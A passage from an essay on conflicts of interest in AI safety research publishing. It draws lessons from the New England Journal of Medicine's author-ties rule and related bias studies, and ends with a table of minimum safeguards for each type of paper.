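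Outsiders can repeat many of the tests in a system card without the developer's permission, by paying list prices for the released model. They can't repeat tests of a version without safeguards, or of a model the company has withdrawn. Replication also comes too late to influence the release. Funders are in the best position to pay for it, since journals have no research budgets and a developer that chose the replicators would create a new competing interest. Funders could start with the few results that regulators or other developers rely on most.

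### Who may write reviews and editorials

Banning authors with ties costs no money, but it can exclude experts. In 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* barred anyone with a financial interest in a company from writing a review or editorial about that company's products or a competitor's. Authors of original studies only had to disclose their ties. The Los Angeles Times (1999) quotes the journal's reason for the difference: "the essence of reviews and editorials is selection and interpretation of the literature." Readers can't easily see which studies a review left out, though they can check a new dataset against its methods.

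Evidence from nutrition supports the distinction. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Of the 22 with an author tied to the food industry, 18 reached a favourable conclusion, compared with one of the nine without. Part of this difference may arise because companies seek out scientists who already like their products. The evidence for medical guidelines is weaker. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely when there were conflicts of interest (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69).

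The journal struggled to enforce its ban. After newspaper reports, it checked its articles and found that 19 of about 40 drug reviews since 1997 had broken the rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top Medical Journal Admits 19 Lapses of Ethics Policy*. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* also found that, of 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline by a committee that didn't meet this requirement.

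In June 2002 the journal relaxed the rule to forbid only "significant" interests. NASW's *Medical Journal Eases Conflict of Interest Rules* (2002) explains that authors could now receive up to $10,000 a year from a company. Stock, options and patents still disqualified them at any value, because the potential earnings have no limit. Major research support from a relevant company within the past two years also disqualified them.

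Drazen, the journal's editor, gave the expertise objection as the reason, arguing that the people who know about new treatments are the ones who develop them, often with company money. In two years, Drazen had managed to publish only one review of a new drug. Kassirer, a former editor, disagreed. In *What the New England Journal of Medicine did* (2011), Kassirer recalled that in the 1990s the editors sometimes had to go far down their list of possible authors, but never settled for someone who knew too little. Kassirer also thought that an author who isn't closely involved in the work often brings a fresh view.

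Kassirer's account is less convincing than it sounds, because some of the 19 lapses date from those years. The journal may have found enough experts partly because it didn't notice their ties. Still, the objection is much weaker for reviews than for experiments, because anyone can read the published papers, even if only a developer's employees may be able to run certain experiments.

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a related objection, that strict standards would drive developers away from conferences. They reply that developers want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel. The second point is right, but the first is a guess, and *JAMA*'s loss of trials is evidence against it. A conference should expect to lose some company papers and decide in advance which claims it would rather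 not publish unchecked.

No major AI conference appears to have a rule like the *New England Journal*'s. The 2002 version of that rule would suit reviews, editorials and policy advice on AI safety. It would exclude nearly all employees of frontier developers, and former employees who kept their shares, but not a professor who once gave a paid lecture. Company experts could still correct factual errors in a draft, as long as the article named them and they had no say over its conclusions. An editor who can't find a qualified author without ties can make an exception and publish the reason.

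The rule can't apply to a system card, whose summary of the risks is in effect a company's editorial about its own product. Authors who cite that summary in a review should present it as the company's view unless someone outside the company has checked the evidence.

### Minimum safeguards by type of paper

These minimums apply in addition to the disclosure form, and an editor with more money or staff could ask for more.

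| Type of paper | Minimum safeguards | If the authors can't meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety paper | Random audit of declarations | Dated correction; a ban for deliberate omissions |
| Experiment by a developer's employees on its own model | Plan registered in advance, with a count of earlier trials; raw results available to the editor | Label the results exploratory |
| Claim that a model is safe enough to release | The same, plus an outsider who has analysed the raw results | Remove the claim or present it only as background |
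| Outside evaluation under a developer's terms | Registered plan; lasting access to the raw results | State which results nobody outside can recheck |
| Review, editorial or policy advice | No author with equity in, or significant income from, a company discussed or its competitors | Publish the reason for an exception |
| System card | Part B of the form; test plans lodged with an outside body; signed statement from an outsider who saw the raw results | Readers treat its safety conclusions as the company's opinion |
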